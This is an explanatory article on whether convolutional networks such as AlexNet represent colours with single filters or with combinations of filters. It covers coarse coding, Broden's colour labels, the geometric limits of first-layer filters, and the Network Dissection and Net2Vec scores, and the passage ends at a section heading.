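# Single filters or combinations: how convolutional networks encode colour and other simple visual features

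## What does it mean for one filter, or many, to represent a colour?

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that learns from examples to recognise what an image shows. It consists of layers of filters, which are small learned pattern detectors that the network applies at every position of the image. After training, some filters respond strongly to things people have words for, such as the colour green or the wheel of a car. Researchers who want to understand these networks have therefore often labelled the filters one by one. This practice assumes that each filter has a meaning of its own and that the network does not spread a concept over many filters.

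Colour is a simple case on which to check that assumption. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, reported that combinations of filters recognised colours up to four times as well as the best single filter did. This is surprising because red seems simple enough for one filter to recognise alone, even if a bedroom may well need many. To interpret the result, we need to know what a filter computes and what it would take for a filter to "represent" red.

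### How a convolutional layer works

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds three numbers, called channels, for the amounts of red, green and blue light. A filter in the first layer covers a small patch of this grid and has one weight for every number in the patch. The network multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. If the sum is negative, a step called the ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces it with zero. With $x_i$ for the numbers in the patch, $w_i$ for the weights and $b$ for the constant, the filter's response is

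$$a = \max\left(0,\; b + \sum_i w_i x_i\right)$$

Suppose a filter covers one pixel and has the weights 1 for red, −0.5 for green and −0.5 for blue, with the constant at zero. A tomato-coloured pixel with the values 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.65. A leaf-coloured pixel with the values 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 gives −0.15, which the ReLU turns into 0. Real filters cover patches many pixels wide, so their weights can also vary across the patch. Positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right make a filter respond to a vertical edge, and a single filter can be sensitive to both colour and pattern.

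The network applies a filter with the same weights at every position of the image. The responses form a grid called the filter's activation map, which shows where the filter responded and how strongly. A layer of 96 filters produces 96 activation maps. The next layer takes these maps as input instead of the three colour channels, so its filters compute weighted sums of earlier responses and can detect more complicated patterns.

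AlexNet, the network used in most experiments on this question, has five convolutional layers, numbered conv1 (next to the pixels) to conv5. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained it on 1.3 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 classes. Training adjusts some 60 million weights and constants to make the classification more accurate. It does not specify that any filter should respond to a colour, so if there is a filter for red, it developed because it helped with the classification. The version examined in *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) has 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters in the five layers. The copy that Fong and Vedaldi examined had about 64 in conv1, judging by the ratio of concepts to filters they give. Findings about AlexNet's filters describe a 2012 design that stronger networks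 replaced years ago.

### Local and distributed codes

The terms used in this dispute are much older than AlexNet. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a representation local if it uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many elements represents each entity, and each element helps represent many entities. In a convolutional layer, the elements are filters and the entities are concepts such as "red" or "dog".

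Hinton and colleagues grant that local codes are easy to understand and that a single element is convenient to name. They add that this understanding can be illusory when the computation actually depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

In neuroscience, the local view is nicknamed the "grandmother cell" view, after a neuron that responds to one particular person or thing. In *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, Bowers, Martin and Gale acknowledge that most neuroscientists and psychologists favour distributed codes for objects and faces, but they argue that the usual experiments don't address the relevant question of how the brain identifies familiar things. On the localist account, each grandmother cell stands for a single familiar thing and plays no direct part in coding any other. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion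 regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers stresses that this applies only to familiar things, and writes that nobody ever claimed that single neurons stand for novel faces or unfamiliar words.

It is unclear which side of that line colours fall on for a network like AlexNet. Its training images contained enormous numbers of red pixels, but it was never trained to name the colour. A localist could fairly argue that the lack of a red filter in AlexNet is no evidence against local codes for categories a system has learned to name.

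The main argument for distributed codes is efficiency, and it applies fairly well to colour. Hinton and colleagues consider continuously varying features, each a point in a $k$-dimensional space. A local code divides this space into small, non-overlapping zones, each with its own unit. Such a code needs 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 units to locate a colour to one part in ten along each of three dimensions, and 8,000 to double that precision. In general, its accuracy grows only with the $k$th root of the number of units.

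Their alternative, coarse coding, uses large zones that overlap. Imagine moving a point along a straight line through the space. Whenever the point crosses the edge of a zone, one unit switches on or off and the pattern of active units changes, so the number of distinguishable positions along the line depends on how many zones the line passes through. A line passes through every zone whose centre lies within one radius of it. The centres that qualify fill a tube around the line, and the cross-section of the tube grows as the radius $r$ to the power $k-1$. With $n$ units, the accuracy $a$ therefore follows

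$$a \propto n\,r^{\,k-1}$$

In a three-dimensional colour space, doubling the radius of every zone makes the code four times as accurate. Although each unit then responds to a wider range of colours, the set of active units specifies the colour more precisely.

Hinton and colleagues also describe the limits of coarse coding. It works when few features are present at once, because crowded features activate overlapping sets of units and different combinations become indistinguishable. It also suits cases in which neighbouring features should have similar effects, because neighbours activate nearly the same units. A single pixel has only one colour, so colour meets the first condition except where a patch straddles a boundary between two surfaces. Colour usually meets the second condition too, since similar shades usually call for similar treatment. Naming is an exception, because two almost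 identical shades on either side of the border between red and orange get different names.

### Complete and exclusive

The 1986 definition of a distributed representation has two parts, and one can hold without the other. A concept may involve several filters that serve no other concept. Fong and Vedaldi therefore ask separately whether a filter encodes a concept completely, so that its response alone is enough to recognise the concept, and whether it encodes the concept exclusively, so that it encodes nothing else.

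A toy layer with three filters (A, B and C) and a world with three colours are enough to show the possible answers. Each cell of the table gives the responses of A, B and C, in that order, to a pixel of that column's colour.

| How A encodes red | Red pixel | Green pixel | Blue pixel | Rule for finding red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely and exclusively | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | A is above 0.5 |
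| Completely but not exclusively | 2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | A is above 1.5 |
| Exclusively but not completely | 1, 0, 0 if bright; 0, 1, 0 if dark | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | A + B is above 0.5 |
| Neither | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | A + C is above 1.5 |

The top row is a purely local code. Bau and colleagues compare this kind of code to a "one-hot" code, a list of numbers in which exactly one entry is nonzero. A alone shows where the red pixels are.

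When A encodes red completely but not exclusively, A's response is enough to detect red, provided the threshold is high enough. But A also responds to green, though more weakly, and only this response separates green from blue, because B responds equally to both. A researcher who labelled A just "the red filter" would be right about red but would fail to explain how the layer handles green.

In the exclusive but incomplete arrangement, filter A responds only to bright reds and filter B only to dark reds, so each misses part of what people call red. Because red takes up two filters and green takes up C, the layer has none left for blue and can represent it only by the absence of any response.

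In the bottom row, every filter responds to two colours. A responds to red and green, and C responds to red and blue, so neither response alone identifies the colour. If both respond, the pixel must be red. Hinton and colleagues describe distributed codes for separate items in the same way. Each unit stands for a set of items, and the active units together identify the item that all their sets share.

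Comparing the best single filter with a combination tests only completeness. If all the colours and shades are equally common, the best single filter for red in the exclusive but incomplete arrangement responds to half of the red pixels and to no pixels of other colours. In the bottom row, it responds to every red pixel, but half of its responses are to another colour. A combination does better than the single filter in both cases, so even a large advantage for combinations does not show that colours share filters. Exclusivity has to be measured separately.

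Real layers don't fit the table neatly, because a layer can represent one colour in one arrangement and another colour in a different one, and both properties come in degrees. Fong and Vedaldi treat a concept as the set of images that show it, and a filter as the set of images that make it respond. They report that in many cases the two sets partly overlap and neither contains the other.

### The counting argument

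One argument for distributed codes requires no experiment. Fong and Vedaldi point out that a layer usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts a network may need to interpret a complex scene. Broden, the labelled image collection that they and Bau and colleagues used for their measurements, covers 1,197 concepts, while AlexNet's layers have between 64 and 384 filters. If each filter stood for only one concept, the largest layer could cover less than a third of the concepts, and a conv1 with 64 filters about one in nineteen. The network must either drop most of the concepts or use combinations of filters.

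The shortage gets worse when concepts can be combined freely. Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* gives the example of a big yellow Volkswagen. A strictly local code needs a neuron for that combination, and it is unclear whether the system should set the neuron aside in advance or create it when such a car appears. A code that represents size, colour and make separately avoids this problem.

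The argument is sound if we assume that one layer has to represent all the concepts. But people chose the 1,197 labels, and AlexNet may not need many of them. Nor does it need to represent every concept in every layer. A conv1 filter covers only a small patch of the image, so no one would expect to find "bedroom" there. Fong and Vedaldi rightly conclude only that the representation must be distributed "at least in part", and counting cannot show which concepts are represented this way.

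The argument is very weak for colours, because Broden has only eleven. Even a conv1 with 64 filters could have five filters for each colour name. A large share of first-layer filters respond to colour. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, asked people to describe AlexNet's filters from the image patches that activated each filter most. The raters could interpret 57 of the 96 filters in conv1, and 36 of those were colour filters, more than three for every colour name.

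Even though the layer has enough filters for eleven colour names, it might still need combinations of filters to represent colours, for several possible reasons. The same filters must also represent edges and textures, and a network may fit more features into a layer than it has filters by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition. Coarse coding may suit a continuous space of colours better than eleven separate detectors would. Or the filters may divide the space of colours cleanly, but at different boundaries from those of English colour names.

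### How Broden labels colours

That last possibility depends on where the colour labels come from. Bau and colleagues assembled Broden (short for "broadly and densely labelled") from five existing image collections, which supplied labels for objects, their parts, materials, textures and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a dark pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

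The colour labels came from a different source, a program that gave every pixel in the collection one of eleven names: black, blue, brown, grey, green, orange, pink, purple, red, white or yellow. These are the basic colour terms of English, which most speakers use consistently and apply to all kinds of objects. The assignment follows the work of Joost van de Weijer, who aimed to name colours in ordinary photographs, with their shadows, reflections and unknown lighting.

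Earlier systems had learned colour names from painted chips that people labelled under controlled light. Van de Weijer, Schmid and colleagues (2009), in *Learning Color Names for Real-World Applications*, instead collected 250 pictures for each name from Google's image search, using queries such as "red+color". Almost a fifth of the pictures did not contain the colour, so they treated each picture as a mixture of colour names and each name as a probability distribution over colour values. They then fitted the distributions to all the pictures together, building in an expectation that the queried colour would be the most common one in each picture.

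This procedure tends to give the same name to colour values that often occur together. A shiny red car has pinkish highlights and dark, shaded panels, and the model's "red" includes all of these along with the strong reds between them. The result is a table, available from Inria's *Color Naming* page, that maps the three values of a pixel to the eleven names. In an example on the page, this method labels a yellow car yellow all over, while labels learned from chips divide the same car into orange, brown and yellow, and label parts of the grey street pink and green.

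Since every pixel gets a colour name, colours are by far the most common labels in Broden. The average colour appears in 59,250 of the collection's more than 60,000 images, compared with 1,703 for the average material and 38 for the average scene. Nearly every photograph contains at least a few pixels of nearly every colour. Whether an image contains red is therefore almost uninformative, and a useful test has to check which of its pixels are red.

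The labels also determine what counts as success for a filter. A pixel's colour name depends only on its three values, so the input to conv1 already contains the information needed to name every colour. The open question is how the filters arrange that information. But "red" in Broden is a region of colour space defined by English usage and a set of web images, and it runs from pinkish highlights to deep shadow. A filter that responds selectively to a region of some other shape will score as an incomplete detector of red. Bau and colleagues warn more generally that a filter matching a concept missing from Broden will not score well, however meaningful it is to a person. A filter tuned precisely to turquoise would be one example, because none of the eleven colour names fits it.

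## Can a single first-layer filter pick out a colour at all?

Broden's eleven colour names divide the space of colours into eleven regions. A first-layer filter with a threshold divides it into only two, along a flat surface. One such cut can separate a good deal of red or blue from everything else, but no choice of weights and threshold can do this for grey or brown. This follows from the response formula by school algebra and is not a published finding.

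### One filter makes one flat cut

Take a patch in which every pixel has the same colour, with values $R$, $G$ and $B$ between 0 and 1. AlexNet's first-layer filters cover 11 × 11 pixels, so each filter has 121 weights per channel and 363 in all. On a uniform patch, the 121 red weights all multiply the same number, so only their sum matters, and the same goes for green and blue. With $w_R$, $w_G$ and $w_B$ for the three sums and $b$ for the constant, the response before the ReLU is

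$$f = w_R R + w_G G + w_B B + b$$

The possible colours fill a cube with black at one corner and white at the opposite one. The other six corners are pure red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. To use the filter as a colour detector, we choose a threshold and count every patch with a higher response as a hit. The colours whose response equals the threshold form a plane through the cube, and the hits are all the colours on one side of it. The ReLU doesn't change this, because it changes only negative responses, which are below any threshold of zero or more.

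The filter from the tomato example, with weights of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, computes $R - (G+B)/2$. The table gives the responses of this filter and two others to six colours, before the ReLU.

| Colour | R, G, B | R − (G+B)/2 | G − B | R − 2G − 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure red | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dark red | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Light red | 1, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Orange | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
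| Brown | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Rose | 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |

The tomato filter gives dark red and brown the same response, 0.4, so no threshold separates them. Orange scores higher, at 0.75, so a threshold low enough to catch dark red also catches orange, while a threshold of 0.9 catches only the purest reds. The filter $G - B$ does separate dark red from brown, giving 0 for dark red and 0.2 for brown.

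With different weights, the tomato filter can separate pure red and dark red from orange and brown. The filter $R - 2G - 2B$ gives both reds at least 0.4 and the other two colours at most 0, so a threshold of 0.2 sorts all four. But its large negative weights on green and blue also exclude light red, which most people would still call red.

No choice of weights lets a filter respond to light red without also responding to orange or rose. Light red lies exactly halfway between those two colours in the cube, so its weighted sum is the average of theirs. An average can't be larger than both of the numbers that went into it, so if light red passes a threshold, at least one of the other two does too.

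### Colours in the middle of the cube

The same reasoning rules out a single filter for grey. Medium grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is the midpoint of black and white, so

$$f(\text{grey}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[f(\text{black}) + f(\text{white})\right] \le \max\left[f(\text{black}),\, f(\text{white})\right]$$

A first-layer filter's linear response to mid-grey is the average of its responses to black and white, so if grey passes a threshold, black or white must pass it too. The same is true of lighter and darker greys, except that the average is weighted. A first-layer filter can therefore detect dark things or bright things, but it can't pick out the greys between them.

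Four more of Broden's eleven names run into the same problem.

| Colour | R, G, B | Midpoint of | A filter that detects it also detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | black and white | black or white |
| Brown | 0.5, 0.25, 0 | black and orange | black or orange |
| Orange | 1, 0.5, 0 | red and yellow | red or yellow |
| Pink | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | red and white | red or white |
| Purple | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | red and blue | red or blue |

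Brown is a particularly clear case because it is essentially dark orange. A filter could respond to orange and, more weakly, to brown, or it could respond to everything dark, including brown. But it can't exceed its threshold for brown while staying below it for both orange and black.

The remaining six names (black, white, red, green, blue and yellow) each apply to a corner of the cube, and a plane can always separate a corner from the rest. A single filter can therefore isolate the purest examples of these colours. The neighbouring colours limit how much more it can isolate, and the example of light red shows that it may not cover everything a name includes. Magenta, which people call pink or purple, is also at a corner, so a filter could detect that shade but not the pinks and purples in the table.

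So a corner of the cube always draws the strongest response of any colour, or ties for it. For example, no first-layer filter responds more to orange than to both red and yellow. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020) reports a similar pattern in small networks tested with fully saturated hues from all around the colour circle. Before training, the hues that most excited or inhibited the filters, in later layers as well as the first, were those with channels at their minimum or maximum values. The paper attributes this to the smoothness of an untrained network's response.

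*Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* reports that AlexNet's colour-responsive first-layer filters are linear and broadly tuned to two directions in colour space. Broad tuning follows from the formula, because a weighted sum declines gradually as a colour moves away from the direction in which the filter responds most, with no sharp boundary where red ends and orange begins.

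The geometric argument covers only patches of uniform colour. Patches in photographs also contain edges and texture, so the 363 weights can't be reduced to three sums. A filter that fails on uniform patches can't be a perfect colour detector, but its error rate on photographs depends on how common the colours it confuses are. In a collection with few white pixels, for example, a filter for "grey or white" would do well at finding grey. Fong and Vedaldi's scores come from photographs, so they reflect these colour frequencies as well as the geometry.

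The argument still holds after the usual image preprocessing, which subtracts an average colour and rescales the channels. This shifts and stretches the RGB cube, but planes stay flat and midpoints stay midpoints. A curved transformation doesn't preserve both. In one experiment, Harris and colleagues converted their images to CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look like equal differences to people. A flat cut in CIELAB is curved in the RGB cube, so some of the midpoint arguments in the table would no longer hold. A single filter still could not pick out grey, because CIELAB also places the greys on a straight line between black and white.

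A complication specific to AlexNet is that, after the ReLU, it divides each first-layer response by a measure of how active the neighbouring filters are. The flat cut describes the responses before this division.

### How a second layer gets around the limit

Without a ReLU in the first layer, a second layer would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum of $R$, $G$ and $B$, and thresholding it still divides colour space along a plane. The ReLU sets negative responses to zero, which lets the second layer combine several responses to enclose a region of colour space from several sides.

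Two first-layer filters with opposite weights are especially useful for this. The filter $G - B$ responds when green exceeds blue, and $B - G$ responds when blue exceeds green. After the ReLU, at most one of them is above zero, so their sum is $|G - B|$, the size of the difference. If we subtract twice that sum from the tomato filter's response, pure red, light red and dark red keep their values of 1, 0.75 and 0.4, while orange and rose drop to −0.25 and brown drops to 0. Together, the three filters separate these reds from the other colours, which none of them could do alone. They still don't fully detect red, because the pink in the second table gets 0.5, more than dark red, and excluding it would take further filters.

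Grey takes three such pairs. With $L$ for the average of the three channels, a second-layer filter can compute

$$g = \max\left(0,\; \tfrac{1}{4} - \left|L - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - |R - G| - |G - B|\right)$$

Each of the three absolute values is the sum of the outputs of two opposite first-layer filters, and all six outputs have negative weights. The response to medium grey is 0.25. For black and white, the brightness term alone is 0.5, so the response is zero. For pure red, the difference between red and green subtracts 1, so the response is also zero. This filter responds only to colours near the middle of the cube.

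InceptionV1, which Google introduced in 2014, contains something close to this design in its trained network. A filter in an early layer, though not the first, responds to images without colour. Nearly all of its large weights are negative and connect it to colour-sensitive filters in the layer before, so it responds when those filters are inactive. It detects the absence of colour in general and does not distinguish grey from black or white.

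The combinations that Fong and Vedaldi compared with single filters also add up first-layer responses after the ReLU, so they are not limited to a flat plane either. For colours such as grey and brown, the architecture alone should therefore give combinations some advantage, even if training had produced the best possible individual filters.

### Why filters come in opposite pairs

The contrast between red and green is a signed quantity. The filter $R - G$ gives 1 for pure red, 0 for every grey and −1 for pure green. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, and from this filter's response alone, green then looks the same as grey. To keep the information about green, the network can learn a second filter, $G - R$, that responds only on the other side. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) gives the general identity, in which the two non-negative responses split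 the signed value $x$ into a positive and a negative part, and their difference restores it:

$$x = \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$$

The ReLU makes pairs of filters useful but not necessary. A single filter that computes $R - G + 1$ never goes below zero, so the ReLU discards none of its output. But the filter outputs 1 for every grey and 0 only for pure green, cyan and the colours on the straight line between them, which makes it a poor signal that something red or green is present.

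AlexNet's first layer mostly uses pairs of filters with roughly opposite weights. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) scaled all its filters to the same length and matched each one with the most nearly opposite filter in the same layer. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is −1 if one filter's weights are the exact negative of the other's and 0 if they are unrelated. In any large set, the most opposite partner will have a somewhat negative value by chance, so they repeated the comparison with random filters. The random values centred slightly below zero, while those in AlexNet's first layer centred well below it. The difference shrank with each successive layer.

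Shang and colleagues also tested the explanation by removing the supposed cause. They replaced the ReLU with a version that outputs both $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$ for every filter, so none needs a partner, and the pairs disappeared. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network with this change and half as many filters had an average error of 9.44%, compared with 10.20% for the original, which had twice as many parameters. The ordinary network had apparently been using many of its early filters to keep the other half of signals it already computed.

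Pairs of opposite filters complicate any attempt to count the filters for a colour. If one filter computes $R - G$ and another computes $G - R$, the natural labels are "red" and "green". Together, the two also carry one signed measurement, which a later layer can read by subtracting one output from the other. Whether it is better to describe them as two filters or as one direction depends on how later layers use them.

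### What trained first layers contain

Most first-layer filters in InceptionV1 are either Gabor filters or colour-contrast filters. Gabor filters have stripes of positive and negative weights that fade out towards the border of the patch, and they respond to edges and fine stripes of a particular orientation. Colour-contrast filters respond to one colour against a roughly complementary one, such as blue against yellow. The same two types dominate the first layers of many other image networks, often in a cleaner form than in InceptionV1.

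Nearly every Gabor filter has a negative counterpart. A filter for "bright on the left, dark on the right" stops responding when the two sides swap, and its counterpart responds instead. The second layer of InceptionV1 contains filters that add such pairs together, much as the sum of $G - B$ and $B - G$ gave a difference without a direction. These filters respond to an edge whichever side is dark, even if its position shifts slightly.

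Networks can learn striped filters without needing to recognise particular objects. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) studies simple networks that learn without class labels, by giving similar outputs to altered copies of one image and different outputs to different images. It proves that for several common kinds of alteration, the best first-layer filters are sinusoids, which are regular waves of positive and negative weights. The proof requires only that an image collection have the same statistics at every position, and it applies to collections of pure noise as well as to photographs. It doesn't cover AlexNet, which learned from class labels.

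Edge filters and colour filters also overlap. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) examined VGG-M, a network similar in structure to AlexNet. For each filter, they averaged the image patches that activated it most, giving more weight to stronger responses. The first-layer averages showed oriented edges of different widths and colours, and 40% of the filters in that layer were selective for colour. *Color Representation in CNNs* (Rafegas and Vanrell, 2017) found that early layers represent coloured edges using a few pairs of opposing colours.

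Edge filters tend to be sensitive to colour because a filter with the same weights in every channel misses some boundaries between colours. Suppose a filter's weights total +1 on the left half of the patch and −1 on the right half in each of the three channels. It gives 3 for white next to black, but 1 − 1 = 0 for pure red next to pure green, because the two colours have the same total across channels. Reversing the green weights and setting the blue weights to zero gives 2 for red next to green, but 0 for white next to black. A filter can respond to both kinds of boundary only if its weights differ between channels, and then the strength of its response depends on the colours.

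*Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Le and Kayal, 2020) proves that a single first-layer filter can't detect edges independently of colour. The paper describes each patch by three numbers, the differences between its two halves in red, green and blue. Random noise has differences near zero, so it sits in the middle of this space. Edges lie around it in every direction, because either half can be the brighter one in any channel. A single filter can only divide the space with a flat plane, which can't separate the middle from everything around it. A filter for grey has the same problem, because grey lies between black and white.

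Le and Kayal confirmed the proof with patches of 5 × 5 pixels that contained either a diagonal edge in random colours or noise. A single filter, trained for 1,000 rounds, averaged 50.2% correct, which is no better than guessing. When they added a second layer on top of smaller first-layer filters, accuracy rose to 92.0% with one filter, 98.5% with two and 99.9% with three. They conclude that reliable detection takes at least three first-layer filters. But most of the improvement came with the first one, which the network applied at several positions before the second layer combined the results, so the extra nonlinear step seems to have mattered more than the number of filters.

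In one network trained on CIFAR-10, the first layer had two filters for the same diagonal edge, one running from deep orange to light blue and the other from light orange to deep blue. It also had two filters for the other diagonal, with opposite colour transitions. When the usual edge filters were replaced with units that discard absolute colour and the direction of each change, the network needed only one copy of each shape, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 82.8% to 77.5%. The colour in the usual edge filters was therefore apparently useful for the task.

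Training also affects how much colour the edge filters carry. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a network on colour photographs to imitate another network trained on data from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness. The imitating network's first layer contained smooth single-colour, colour-opponent and Gabor-like edge filters. Within a filter, the patterns for red, green and blue resembled one another much more than in an ordinarily trained network, whose filters looked noisier. The imitating network was also much less accurate on photographs, at 53.5% compared with 73.9% for the ordinary network. A second version, also trained on the true class labels, reached 69.7%, and its colour channels were about as similar to one another as those in the ordinary network.

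A filter's appearance is weak evidence of what training has done to it. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared the first layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10 under four learning rules with the first layer of an untrained network. All five had patches of opposing colours and no clear Gabor patterns. Random weights rarely balance across the three channels, so an untrained filter usually responds more to some colours than to others. The human raters who picked out AlexNet's colour filters judged each one by the image patches that drew its strongest responses, which can't show where the filter's plane cuts through the colours that draw weaker ones.

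## How much better do combinations of filters recognise colours?

The geometry of colour space limits what a first-layer filter can do, but how well trained filters pick out colours in photographs has to be measured. Bau and colleagues ran AlexNet on the Broden images and counted how many pixels each filter got right on its own. Fong and Vedaldi extended the test to weighted sums of filters. The sums did at least as well as the best single filter for most concepts in every layer, and up to four times better for colours. But the published scores for single filters are low. The best first-layer filter for red overlaps with the labels on only about a tenth of the pixels that either the filter or the labels mark as red.

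### Scoring one filter

Network Dissection, a method from Bau and colleagues, measures how much the areas where a filter responds strongly overlap with the areas that carry a label. It runs every image in the collection through the network and records each filter's activation map, with no further training.

A response is a number, but an outline requires a yes or a no at every pixel, so the method needs a threshold. A single value for all filters wouldn't work, because some filters produce much larger responses than others. Bau and colleagues therefore give each filter $k$ its own firing threshold $T_k$, chosen so that the filter's response $a_k$ exceeds it at 0.5% of all positions in all images:

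$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Every filter thus fires at one position in 200, whether it responds to something common or to something rare.

Activation maps are coarser than photographs. In AlexNet's conv5, the map has only 13 × 13 positions. The method enlarges each map to the size of the label mask by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new positions with weighted averages of their neighbours, and then applies the threshold. This gives a set of pixels $M_k(x)$ that filter $k$ marks in image $x$. With $L_c(x)$ for the pixels labelled as concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union (IoU):

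$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator counts the pixels that have the label and are marked by the filter. The denominator counts the pixels that meet at least one of these conditions. Suppose 1,000 pixels in a set of images are red and a filter marks 500 pixels, 300 of them red. The intersection is 300, the union is 1,000 + 500 − 300 = 1,200, and the IoU is 0.25. Because the counts are added up across all the images before dividing, an image with a lot of red counts for more than an image with a little. Fong and Vedaldi call this the set IoU, to distinguish it from scores for individual images.

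Bau and colleagues call a filter a detector of a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. This standard is generous, because a filter that marks as many pixels as have the label scores 0.04 when only one in 13 of its marked pixels is correct. They report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of the networks stable. When a filter passes the cut-off for several concepts, they label it with the one that scores highest.

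### What the labels look like, layer by layer

Colours and textures dominate the labels in conv1 and conv2, while conv5 has more detectors for objects and parts. This fits the usual account of these networks, in which early layers detect simple patterns and later layers combine them.

Bau and colleagues also checked the labels against human judgement, using a copy of AlexNet trained to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene. Raters saw 15 images for each filter, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had looked at the same filters earlier. The test covered only the filters that people had been able to interpret. Zhou and colleagues break down the results by kind of concept. The last three columns of the table give the share of labels the raters accepted.

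| Layer | Interpretable filters | Colour filters among them | Network Dissection, all filters | Network Dissection, colour filters | Human labels, colour filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 37% | 44% | 92% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 56% | 53% | 80% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 54% | 55% | 82% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 59% | 42% | 84% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 71% | 67% | 100% |

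In conv1, raters accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. For textures, they accepted 26% of the automatic labels, but also only 68% of the human ones. The colour results are more informative, because people agreed almost perfectly about what a first-layer colour filter responds to, yet the automatic label was wrong more often than right. Bau and colleagues attribute the low acceptance in conv1 to Broden's vocabulary, whose colours and textures describe only a minority of the filters well. For example, a filter for a contrast between two colours gets whichever label overlaps with it most.

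The table also shows colour filters becoming rarer with depth, from more than a third of conv1 to less than a twentieth of conv5. The filters a network develops depend on its task. Bau and colleagues found almost no colour detectors in conv5 of a network that had learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs, and so never received colour as input.

Scores for single filters don't measure how much a whole layer encodes about red. Bau and colleagues say that their score measures how well single filters line up with single concepts, not what the full set of filters can distinguish. A layer with no detector for red might still separate red from everything else if we read several filters together.

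### Scoring a weighted sum

Fong and Vedaldi keep the firing thresholds and add a set of learned weights. For each concept they train one weight $w_k$ per filter, and they predict a mask $M$ for image $x$ as follows:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}\left[A_k(x) > T_k\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $A_k(x)$ is the activation map of filter $k$. The bracket equals 1 where the filter's activation exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, so each filter adds either its full weight or nothing. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A pixel counts as showing the concept if this value exceeds ½, which happens exactly when the sum is positive.

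A made-up layer might have one filter for bright red, one for dark red and one for orange, and training for "red" might give them the weights 1.5, 1 and −2. Where only the bright-red filter fires, the weighted sum is 1.5, the sigmoid gives 0.82 and the pixel counts as red. Where only the dark-red filter fires, the sigmoid gives 0.73 and the pixel also counts as red. Where the bright-red and orange filters fire together, the sum is −0.5, the sigmoid gives 0.38 and the pixel doesn't count as red. The combination therefore covers shades that either red filter alone would miss, and it excludes some of the oranges that the bright-red filter responds to.

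The recogniser is deliberately simple. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) points out that the input image already contains enough information to find the concept, since people can outline it by looking. A sufficiently powerful recogniser could probably extract red from almost any layer, and we would learn little from its success about how the layer arranges its information. The paper describes the weights as defining a flat surface in the space of filter responses, with the concept on one side and everything else on the other. A first-layer filter cuts through the colour cube in the same way, but there the axes are red, green and blue instead of filters.

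A single filter is a special case of this formula, with a weight of 1 for that filter and 0 for all the others. With ideal weights, a combination therefore can't do worse than the best single filter on the training images. Combinations usually do better, as expected, so the informative results are the size of the gain and whether it holds on images not used for training.

For the second of these, Fong and Vedaldi split the images into training and validation sets. They use the training images to choose the best single filter and to fit the weights for the combination, then report both scores on the validation images. Bau and colleagues had used one set of images for everything. In two smaller changes, Fong and Vedaldi threshold the maps before enlarging them and use a slightly simpler method to enlarge them.

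Fong and Vedaldi's formula also differs from the original in a way they don't list. Bau and colleagues sum over every image that has some label of the same category, so a filter for dogs gets a lower score if it fires on a cat in a photograph without dogs. Fong and Vedaldi sum only over images that contain the concept. This hardly matters for colours, because nearly every Broden image contains nearly every colour, but it can matter a lot for rare objects. The conv1 filter that scores 0.098 on red scores 0.219 on bird feeders, presumably because Broden has few pictures of bird feeders and the ones it has are red.

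### How the weights are learned

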